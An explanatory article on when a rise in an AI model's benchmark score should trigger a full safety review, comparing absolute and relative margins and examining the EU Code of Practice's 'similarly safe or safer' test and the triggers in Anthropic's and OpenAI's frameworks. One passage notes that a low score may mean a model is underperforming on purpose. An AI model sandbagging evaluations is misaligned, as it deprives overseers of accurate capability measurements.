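# When a rise in an AI model's evaluation score should trigger review: absolute and relative margins

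## What is a score-change trigger, and what are absolute and relative margins?

A score-change trigger is a rule that requires further review of an AI model when its score on a test differs from an earlier model's score by more than a set margin. Such rules are useful mainly because a thorough safety assessment takes a lot of expert time, and many new models differ only slightly from ones that experts have already examined. The size and type of the margin determine how large a difference in score must be to require review.

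Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 hazardous-capability tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its current model solves 10 and the successor solves 14, so the score has risen by 4 percentage points, or 40% relative to the old score. If the developer's rule requires review after a rise of more than 5 percentage points, the successor doesn't need review and can be released on the basis of the old model's assessment. If the rule instead requires review after a relative rise of more than 20%, the successor gets a full assessment, with expert testing, perhaps outside evaluators, and a written decision about the risk.

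### Notation

Let p0 be the baseline score, meaning the earlier score that serves as the point of comparison, and p1 the new score. Both are shares between 0 and 1. There are three common ways to express the change:

- absolute change: p1 − p0
- relative change: (p1 − p0) / p0
- odds ratio: [p1 / (1 − p1)] ÷ [p0 / (1 − p0)]

In the example, the absolute change is 0.04 and the relative change is 0.40. The odds of success are successes divided by failures, so they rise from 10/90 (about 0.11) to 14/86 (about 0.16). The odds ratio is about 1.47.

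An absolute margin a fires when p1 is greater than p0 + a. A relative margin r fires when p1 is greater than p0 × (1 + r). From a baseline of 10%, the 5-point margin fires above 15% and the 20% margin fires above 12%, so a score of 14% triggers review only under the relative margin. From a baseline of 60%, the thresholds are 65% and 72%, so the absolute margin is stricter.

Relative change depends on whether you count successes or failures. In the example, successes rose by 40%, but failures fell by only 4.4%, from 90 to 86. The odds ratio avoids this problem because its value for failures is 1 divided by its value for successes. A rule written in odds therefore gives the same result either way. The drawback is that few people have a sense of whether an odds ratio of 1.47 is large.

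### Percent and percentage points

Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) gives the official formula for a percentage change as the later number divided by the earlier one, minus 1, times 100. A rise in score from 10 to 14 is therefore a 40% change. A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. Eurostat's *Percentage change and percentage points* (2021) associates percentage change with comparisons over time and percentage points with differences between percentages. A comparison of two models' test scores is both, so this convention does not settle whether a rule's margin is in percent or percentage points.

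A rule that says only something like "a 10% increase" could mean either margin. From a baseline of 10%, the threshold is 11% if the increase is relative and 20% if it is absolute. On the set of 100 tasks, that means solving one more task or ten more. As Pannell Discussions' *Describing changes in percentages* points out, a reader can only guess which is meant, and may guess wrong. In a safety rule the guess is unlikely to be neutral, because a developer in a hurry to release has an obvious reason to prefer 20%, and a regulator can't prove from the wording that this reading is wrong.

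Writing "percentage points" makes an absolute margin clear. For a relative margin, Pannell Discussions suggests "a factor of", as in a figure that rose by a factor of 27 percent. That phrase seems likely to cause confusion too, so a rule that people will argue over is better stated with the formula and a worked example.

### A cheap test that decides whether to run a costly one

Score-change triggers are part of a two-stage process. A developer first fully assesses a model and concludes that its risk is acceptable. That model becomes the reference model, and its score on a light-weight benchmark (a cheap, usually automated test) is p0. The developer later runs the same benchmark on a successor and gets p1. If the rise from p0 to p1 is within the margin, the developer relies on the old assessment for the new model. If the rise exceeds the margin, the new model needs its own full assessment.

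The stages differ greatly in effort. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, describes current practice among the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers. Comparisons with earlier models rely mostly on automated benchmarks and take days. The next stage tests for a specific skill that experts think is a barrier to causing severe harm, such as laboratory technique for biological weapons. For models near a threshold of concern, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings are worrying. The stage after that uses simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack with and without the model's help. The Forum calls these simulations extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them for every model.

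The outcome of the low-effort stage can affect how much scrutiny a new model gets. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models. The code has its own score condition, which contains no number. Under the template, a developer may run lighter-touch evaluations, cut back external evaluation and monitoring after release, and simplify its reporting if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Besides meeting the score condition, the developer must find no materially different risk scenarios and know of no other change, for instance in architecture or deployment, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

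Cheap tests are better at ruling risk out than at establishing it. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, give an example from software security. The HonestCyberEval test gives the model the segments of code that contain a planted vulnerability. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. If higher-risk indicators appear, they suggest moving on to BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions security experts work in, or to CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities and seems to cost the most of the three.

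The same logic applies to a rise in score. If a model scores 10% on a simplified test and its successor scores 14%, the rise weakens the argument that the old assessment covers the new model, which was the only reason for skipping a full assessment. The rise does not show that the successor is 40% more dangerous, or more dangerous at all.

The two models also need to be tested under comparable conditions. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do, strongly affects scores. If the successor was tested with better tools than its predecessor, some of the 4-point gain is due to the tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting the models consistently, checking that test questions have not leaked into the training data, and checking whether low scores reflect inability or refusal to answer.

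Even a fair comparison of total scores doesn't show whether two models solve the same tasks. If the old model solved 10 tasks and its successor solves a different 10, the absolute and relative changes are both zero and the odds ratio is 1, so no margin will trigger a review. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) measure differences in the models' answers separately, comparing them question by question and adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. They found these differences mostly independent of the change in overall capability, so either can be large while the other is small.

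### What the two errors cost

A trigger can fire when the underlying capability has not risen by the margin (a false alarm), or fail to fire when a rise matters for risk (a missed change). The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which error it is making in the 10% to 14% case. The four extra tasks out of 100 could be luck, or they could include the one step that had previously stopped every would-be attacker.

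False alarms mainly waste expert time, and few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Mougan and colleagues add that evaluations also use computing power and can be intrusive, for example when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model. These burdens matter under EU law because regulators must respect proportionality, so they may not demand a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one would be equally effective. A missed change means that a more dangerous model is used with safeguards the developer chose for a weaker one.

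The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests, so developers may err on the side of assessing too many models. Suppose a full assessment costs C, missing a dangerous change causes a loss of L, and q is the probability that a particular score rise reflects such a change. If the assessment would catch the problem, it is worth running whenever q × L is greater than C. If L is 200 times C, the assessment is worth running whenever q is above 0.5%.

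This is a strong argument for narrow margins, though weaker than it looks, because nobody has a trustworthy figure for L. C isn't fixed either, since experts who spend two weeks on a harmless update are unavailable for the model that needed them. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes the same tension in deciding which models the EU should class as posing systemic risk. Including too many models burdens developers, especially small ones, while including too few leaves serious dangers unaddressed.

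A time limit makes sense as a second condition that forces review even if the score has stayed within the margin, but not as a replacement for margins. Reviewing on a fixed schedule alone would lead to both errors again, because updates would come too late when capabilities move fast and experts would waste effort when little has changed. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) did not agree on how often developers should update their risk models, but they generally thought that substantive changes, such as the release of a significantly more capable model, should prompt an update.

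### Level thresholds, score changes and inputs

People often confuse score-change triggers with two other kinds of rule. A level threshold requires action when a score or capability reaches a fixed value, whatever the earlier score was. In METR's template, for example, a model reaches the risk tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An input trigger depends on what went into the model and needs no test score. One example is the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), which the chairs of the EU code discuss in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another is the suggestion in METR's template to run a light evaluation each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles.

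The three rules can give different results for the same model. The hypothetical cases below use a level threshold at a score of 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points, and an input trigger at twice the reference model's training compute.

| New model compared with the reference model | Level threshold | Score-change trigger | Input trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises from 49% to 51%, same compute | fires | does not fire | does not fire |
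| Score rises from 10% to 30%, same compute, better training data | does not fire | fires | does not fire |
| Score rises from 10% to 11%, three times the compute | does not fire | does not fire | fires |

A rule's wording can make an input trigger look like a score-change trigger. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, records an earlier Anthropic rule that applied to models "notably more performant" than before. The rule defined that phrase as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which made it an input trigger. Anthropic later dropped the definition.

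Inputs are attractive because a developer knows them before running any tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. They regard quantities such as fine-tuning compute as a faster and generally cheaper substitute for measuring behaviour. However, experiments first have to show that these quantities predict the change in behaviour.

Level thresholds and score-change triggers work best together. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a modest rise may be acceptable without deeper testing when a model is far from any dangerous level, because even a large measurement error would not put it near the threshold. But a small rise close to the threshold could be meaningful progress towards danger. The Forum also notes that many developers may set in advance a size of rise that triggers fuller assessment however far the model is from the threshold,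 in case the model has gained abilities that the benchmark does not capture. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines "alert thresholds" that flag an approaching capability level with a further risk assessment after "a material increase in performance", which it does not quantify.

### Scores for capability and scores for unwanted behaviour

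The scores discussed so far rise as a model becomes more capable. Other tests measure how often a model does something it should not, such as lying or complying with a dangerous request. Vanschoren argues that regulators need both kinds, because a model with unremarkable general abilities may still be unusually willing to help with an attack. He reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that try to draw out dangerous or illegal responses. Developers have also set rules based on such scores. Zhu records that xAI formerly had a level threshold for dishonesty, with a target of dishonest answers less than half the time on a test named MASK.

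A rise matters for either kind of score, and the same formulas apply. A fall can matter too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unexpectedly low capability score may justify more testing, because the set-up may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour a measure that counts movement in both directions. It adds up the absolute differences across several capabilities, so a gain of 3 on one and a loss of 3 on another total 6 rather than zero. They leave the threshold open as a policy choice.

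For unwanted behaviour, the effect of a relative margin also depends on whether developers report the good outcome or the bad one. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and its successor refuses 86, the refusal rate has fallen by 4.4% in relative terms, while the number of harmful answers has risen by 40%, from 10 to 14. An absolute margin gives the same result for either measure, because both change by 4 percentage points. A 20% relative margin would trigger review if applied to harmful answers, but if applied to the refusal rate, it would not do so until refusals fell below 72. By then the model would be answering 28 harmful requests in every 100, almost three times as many as before.

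## How much may scores rise before the law requires a full assessment?

The closest thing to a score-change trigger in AI law is a test in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. A provider (a company that places a model on the EU market) may skip some safety duties for a new model if its benchmark scores exceed an earlier model's by no more than a "negligible" margin. The test doesn't include a number for this margin, so the provider has to decide whether negligible means one percentage point, one percent of the old score or something else, and defend that choice to the regulator.

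The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it gives only limited protection to a provider whose margin is too wide.

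Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the test in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They call a model that passes it a "similarly safe or safer model" and the earlier model a "safe reference model". Both labels apply to one risk at a time, so a new model can count as similarly safe or safer for harmful manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The Code requires every provider to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

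### Which earlier models qualify

Under Appendix 2.1, the earlier model has an acceptable track record if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. It also qualifies if the provider has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The cut-off date allows models that nobody assessed under the Code to serve as reference models. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market. All three were released before the Code, so each could serve as its own developer's reference model if it meets the other conditions. This matters less as time passes, because a new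 flagship model will probably score higher than one from mid-2025. But a provider that releases a small, cheap model could still benefit from the cut-off date.

The provider must also know enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and the tools it can use. Providers are presumed to know enough about their own models. The presumption covers another company's model only if the provider has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. It probably doesn't cover an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) if the developer keeps the training details secret.

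Lastly, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If that model later stops qualifying as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### What the new model has to show

Whatever the scores, Appendix 2.2 rules out the status if the provider foresees a materially different risk scenario, knows of a difference (in safeguards, for instance) that could materially raise the risk, or has any other reason to think the risk is materially higher. For example, a new model that can operate laboratory equipment does not qualify if its predecessor could not, even if their benchmark scores are identical.

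The score condition applies to "relevant" benchmarks that are both light-weight and at least state of the art. The Code doesn't list any, so the choice of tests is the provider's to justify. The new model's scores must "all" be lower than or equal to the old ones, which means that one clear rise on one relevant benchmark is enough to fail. (With many benchmarks, chance alone will produce some rises.)

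The provider must run these light-weight benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which brings in the Code's standards for scientific rigour and elicitation. The quick automated checks that providers run during development don't have to meet those standards, so their results can't simply be reused to claim the status. The provider must also compare single versions of each model, not the average of a model family.

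Read literally, the condition gives the wrong result for any test on which a high score is good. If a benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, a fall from 90% to 60% would satisfy "lower than or equal to". The drafters presumably had capability tests in mind, and a drop in refusals would still be a known difference that could raise the risk.

Three phrases then determine how much a score may rise:

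- The new scores may match the old ones "within a negligible margin of error".
- The provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in the risk.
- The provider must build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The first two phrases favour the provider and the safety margin works against it. One way to put the error allowance and the safety margin together is

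p1 ≤ p0 + e − s

where e is the allowance for error and s the safety margin. If s is larger than e, the new model has to score below the old one to pass. With e at 1 percentage point and s at 2, a model whose predecessor scored 4% would need 3% or less. The exception for minor increases then offers a separate way through, which depends on risk and has no fixed score.

Appendix 2 gives no value for any of these quantities and does not indicate whether to measure a rise in percentage points or as a share of the baseline. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "negligible", "minor" or "material". Measure 4.1 is stricter about level thresholds, requiring a provider's risk tiers to be measurable.

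### A rise from 4% to 6%

Suppose a provider's reference model solves 4% of the tasks on a light-weight cyberattack benchmark and the new model solves 6%. The absolute change is 2 percentage points, the relative change is 50% and the odds ratio is about 1.53. The table applies several readings of Appendix 2.2 to this example. Its numerical allowances are illustrative because the Code sets none.

| Reading | Highest score that passes | Result at 6% |
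|---|---|---|
| No rise at all | 4% | fails |
| No rise, less a safety margin of 1 point | 3% | fails |
| Relative margin of 10% | 4.4% | fails |
| Absolute margin of 3 points | 7% | passes |
| Any rise within measurement error | depends on the number of tasks | may pass |
| Any minor rise without a material increase in risk | no fixed score | depends on the risk argument |

A provider would probably argue first that the absolute change, 2 points on a 100-point scale, looks negligible, and that the new model still fails 94 tasks in 100. The provider could add that one of the Code's recitals (the introductory statements that guide interpretation) calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk and says that providers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

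The regulator can answer that the model now succeeds 50% more often than its predecessor, an increase few people would call negligible. It can also cite one recital that requires everyone to read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and another that invokes the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

The provider's better argument is that "margin of error" is a statistical phrase, and if the benchmark has 100 tasks, the whole difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck. But accepting this argument would give a provider that wanted to keep the status a reason to choose a smaller, less precise benchmark. With 1,000 tasks, the same scores would mean 60 successes instead of 40, and luck would be a much weaker explanation.

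The regulator has two replies. First, the margin of error must be negligible, so a benchmark too small to tell 4% from 6% arguably can't support a claim of equality. Second, the safety margin exists partly because of measurement error, so an imprecise test should make the rule stricter. The glossary supports the regulator, since its examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power.

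The provider could still rely on the exception for minor increases, accepting that the rise is real but arguing that a model solving 6% of simplified tasks adds nothing material to the risk of a serious cyberattack. This argument is strongest if both models are far below the provider's next risk tier and the newly solved tasks resemble the old ones. It's weak if the new model has solved a type of task that no model had solved before. The provider has to make this case in its report to the AI Office, where Measure 7.3 requires it to justify how both models meet the criteria.

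This last route seems to fit the text best. The error allowance covers differences that may not be real, and the exception for minor increases covers real differences that don't matter. Neither requires a choice between points and percentages. But the rule is then no longer a quick test, because showing that a rise doesn't matter takes some of the risk analysis that comparing scores was meant to save. Two careful people could also still disagree about the 4% to 6% case.

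### How METR's template interprets the test

METR's example framework, revised in November 2025, turns Appendix 2 into a policy that a company could adopt. It keeps the phrase "within a negligible margin of error" without adding a figure. METR suggests figures elsewhere in the template, for example for effective compute, so the lack of one here is some evidence that a careful reader finds no number in the Code.

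The template does settle some smaller points. It limits the comparison to capability benchmarks, which removes the problem with refusal rates. It adds changes in how people use the model to the list of differences that could raise the risk. Its safety margin is the one the Code requires when a provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Besides measurement error, that margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that failed to bring out what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. A provider that followed the template would struggle to defend the 3-point allowance in the table.

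METR also revised its view of how much a provider can skip. Its August 2025 version listed lighter-touch evaluations as one of the concessions for a similarly safe model. The November version lists them among the things the developer will still do, to confirm that the model remains within its established bounds. The November reading is more cautious, because without continued testing nobody would notice if a model no longer qualified as similarly safe.

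The template has limited authority. METR says it does not consider the document state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend these terms if there were no regulation.

### What a provider gains from the status

The status removes or reduces four duties.

| Duty | Without the status | With the status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the provider searches early and can't find any | The provider's own evaluations are enough |
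| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | The provider needn't give this access |
| Report updates (Measure 7.6) | The AI Office gets an updated report on the provider's most capable models at least every six months | No six-monthly update, if the status covers every risk the provider has identified |
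| Publication (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes summaries of its report and safety framework where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | No summary of the report, and none of the framework if all the provider's models have the status |

The provider still has to assess every model before placing it on the market, although it can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate. It also has to write a report on the model, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft. So when a model fails the score condition, the main change is that people outside the company examine it and the public learns something about the results.

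This makes an overly generous margin harder to detect. If a provider wrongly treats a rise from 4% to 6% as negligible, the independent evaluators who might have found the mistake don't test the model. The check then falls to the AI Office, which receives all the evaluation results that bear on the risk, an account of how the provider scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It can also ask for more samples.

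The AI Office may not get these materials before release, because a provider it considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. The provider must first send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, but that report doesn't have to justify the model's similarly safe status. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the scores that exempted the model from outside testing.

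### When a provider has to reassess a model

Measure 1.2 requires light evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the provider sets and justifies in its safety framework. Its examples of trigger points include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, the number or type of users, and the tools available to the model. A rise in score isn't among the examples. Scores matter afterwards, because the provider has to deepen the assessment or repeat all of it depending on the results of the light evaluations.

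A full reassessment is compulsory when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Measure 7.6 gives several examples:

- A condition has arisen that the provider had said would invalidate its case.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training or more computing power per answer.
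- People use the model in materially different ways or have built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A provider that deliberately changes a model must complete the reassessment before releasing the changed model. In other cases, the provider has a "reasonable" time to complete it.

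The second example is effectively a score-change trigger, but its wording differs from that of Appendix 2. A change must be "material" to force a reassessment, but "negligible" or "minor" to preserve the similarly safe status. A 2-point rise could be too large to count as negligible or minor, yet too small to count as material.

Which standard applies may depend on how the provider built the model. Under a Commission guideline that METR quotes, anything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the main stage of training) is part of the same model's lifecycle, not a new model. If the rise from 4% to 6% comes from extra training after release, the provider must reassess when there are reasonable grounds to think the change is material. If the same rise comes from a new pre-training run, the model is new, and the provider has to show that the rise is negligible or minor to get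 the concessions.

The six-monthly report is a backstop for the provider's most capable models, because it is based on a full reassessment even if nobody has noticed a material change. A provider can skip it if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. The last exemption is awkward, because a time limit is most useful when somebody may have misjudged a small rise or a series of them. The provider must still review its safety framework at least every 12 months. That review covers whether the provider's processes suit the risks and whether it has followed them, but doesn't require fresh tests of each model.

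### Why there is no number, and who could supply one

The concept seems to have entered the Code under other names in the third draft, in March 2025. Project DISCO, an industry blog, listed "safe-originator model" and "safely derived model" among the draft's new concepts and complained that the draft lacked clarity. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, cited Measure II.4.2 as the source of the relief for derived models in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and welcomed it as a way to avoid duplicated effort.

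If the final terms developed from these, the test became broader. "Derived" suggests a model built from the earlier one, which would share most of its properties. Appendix 2 allows a comparison between models with no common origin, provided that the company knows enough about the reference model. The argument then depends more on the benchmark scores.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the chairs warned that the final Code wouldn't either. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. A performance indicator is not the same as a score margin, so one of the drafts may still have set a figure for a permissible rise. But omitting the indicators is consistent with the final text, in which the provider explains its judgement and the AI Office reviews the explanation.

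This approach is reasonable because a margin that suits a benchmark with 1,000 easy questions won't suit one with 40 hard ones, and benchmarks go out of date faster than laws. But someone has to specify what an open standard requires. The chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

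The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The European Commission's overview of the Code mentions guidelines on key concepts and a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help ensure the Code is applied consistently. It mentions no guidance on Appendix 2. The Taskforce would be a natural place to agree on a margin, or at least on whether to count in points or percentages. If the AI Office challenges a provider's margin, outsiders may not hear about it, because EU law requires the reports to be kept confidential.

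### Other legal triggers

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models set a threshold for a related case, in which a company modifies somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it. As a rule, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If training the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

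This is an input trigger with a relative margin. Its advantage over Appendix 2 is that anyone with the two compute figures can work out the result. But a fine-tuner who spends 10^24 operations stays below the threshold even if the model's score on a cyberattack benchmark rises from 4% to 40%.

Commitment 6 of the Code contains another comparative rule without a margin. A provider needn't apply the Code's security measures to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because thieves gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they could download. A model that only matches the downloadable one doesn't qualify, and the Code doesn't specify how to determine which model is inferior when one is better at chemistry and the other at hacking.

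California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act sets no score margin for substantial modification. Instead, each developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is large enough to require a report, and must follow that framework. A vague description might satisfy this duty, but outsiders can still read the criterion and compare it with those of other companies. In the EU, by contrast, the reasoning behind a claim of similar safety goes to the AI Office, and the provider may not have to publish even a summary.

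The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year, regardless of how much their models' scores had changed. The review had to account for changes in the models' capabilities. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

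## How do AI developers decide that a new model has changed enough to need review?

From 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic tied safety testing to multiples of effective compute, such as a doubling or a fourfold rise. Both have since moved away from this. OpenAI now relies mainly on performance levels set in advance, while Anthropic judges whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Neither company's framework gives a number for how far a benchmark score may rise before a full assessment is due, so the frameworks don't fill the gap that the EU code leaves.

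### Multiples of compute

The simplest rule appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plan for tracking catastrophic risks published on 18 December 2023. OpenAI committed to evaluating its most advanced models at every doubling of effective compute during training, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework* adds that OpenAI would first fine-tune each model for dangerous capabilities, then test it with and without its safeguards.

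OpenAI would test each time effective compute doubles, which is a relative margin of 100% applied to an input rather than to an evaluation score. If a training run ends with eight times the effective compute of the last model tested, OpenAI would test at 2, 4 and 8 times that model's level.

Anthropic (2023) had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy three months earlier, with a commitment to test its models periodically for warning signs of dangerous abilities. The interval was three months. Version 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and set out a two-stage process. A preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

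- The model was notably more performant on automated tests in risky domains, which Anthropic defined as a rise of at least four times in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. If none of these triggers applied, the model needed no further testing. The rule combined a relative margin, a time limit and the officer's judgement.

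Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this test when it took effect on 14 May 2025. For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the ways attackers might use the model, test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. It aimed to finish within about a month. Anthropic dropped the test when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

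### What a fourfold rise measures

Effective compute sounds like an input, but Anthropic's definition makes it closer to a test score. A rise of K times means that the new model's performance has improved by as much as it would have if Anthropic had trained the old model with K times the compute. Applying the definition takes roughly four steps:

1. Train models of different sizes with the old method and plot their performance against compute.
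2. Measure the new model's performance on the same tasks.
3. Read off how much compute the old method would have needed to match it.
4. Divide that figure by the compute that went into the old model.

Suppose the old model took 10^25 operations to train. The new one took 2 × 10^25, but performs as well as the old training method would have with 5 × 10^25. Its effective compute has risen fivefold, with a factor of 2 from extra computation and 2.5 from better algorithms. Anthropic's rule would have required a comprehensive assessment of this model, although its actual compute had only doubled.

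The fourfold rule therefore compares performance, as a score-change trigger does, but expresses the difference in units of compute. An outsider would need the company's scaling curve to check the result. Anthropic said it might replace the metric and called the measurement an open research question.

A relative margin suits compute because training runs differ by factors of ten or a hundred, and there is no maximum. An absolute margin would work badly because an extra 10^25 operations would give a model trained with 10^24 eleven times the compute, but a model trained with 10^26 only 10% more. Performance also tends to improve by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, at least over some range. If every tenfold increase adds 10 points to a benchmark score, a fourfold increase adds about 6 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6. Over that range,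 a relative margin on compute has much the same effect as an absolute margin on the score.

### How often these rules would fire

Anthropic estimated how fast the most advanced models improved from 2018 to May 2024. Each year, training compute grew by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main stage of training contributed a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to a factor of about 35 a year. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate, so the second row below is rougher than the first.

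| What counts as progress | Growth per year | Time to double | Time to rise fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms | 11.8 times | 3.4 months | 6.7 months |
| Compute, algorithms and later improvements | 35 times | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pre-training, so the first row applies to its rule. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes nearly seven months, so the six-month limit would usually trigger an assessment first. But compute doesn't grow smoothly at a single company. A new generation of model can use many times the compute of the last, and the fourfold margin would then trigger an assessment at once.

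The two conditions applied separately, so gains under one didn't count toward the other. Suppose a model had 3.9 times the effective compute of its reference model and five months of later improvements. At a rate of 3 times a year, five months of improvements multiply the gain by about 1.6, for a total of roughly sixfold. Neither condition would have been met, and only the Responsible Scaling Officer could have required a comprehensive assessment.

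Anthropic doubled the time limit from three months to six in version 2 of its policy. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of evaluations had finished three days late under the old limit. The company says it made the change because a three-month cycle led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This seems fair, since some of those evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. But the longer limit lets more change go unexamined. Anthropic's own estimate implies that later improvements amount to a factor of about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six.

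### Why compute became a weaker guide

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, can raise a score without a new pre-training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the 2023 plan, gives this as a reason for changing how the company tests models. Advances in reasoning produce new capabilities with less training than before, so OpenAI releases better models more often and needs evaluations that can keep up.

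The problem is most obvious when a developer builds two models from the same pre-training run. If reasoning training raises the score on a cyberattack benchmark from 10% to 30%, a measure that covers only pre-training shows no change. Anthropic knew about this gap and used calendar time for improvements made after pre-training because it had no metric for their effect.

Tools cause a similar difficulty, because giving an existing model a place to run code or a better program for managing its work can make it more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

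Compute is still useful as an early warning, but a developer that relied on it alone would miss many of the changes that now matter most.

### OpenAI's predetermined performance levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has no compute multiple for testing. It covers any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a report on its safeguards. The examples include:

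- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it or download it
- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

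Major new models therefore get tested no matter how little they have improved. A rise in capability matters mainly for updates and smaller models, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for "unexpectedly significant". If a model's status is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides.

The word "unexpectedly" makes the comparison unusual because it depends on what OpenAI predicted. Suppose two updates each raise a score from 10% to 20%, and OpenAI expected the first to reach 19% and the second to reach 11%. Only the second result is a surprise. Reviewing surprises makes some sense, because a surprise suggests that the company doesn't understand what its training did. But a large expected rise can be just as dangerous, and a team could avoid surprises by forecasting large rises.

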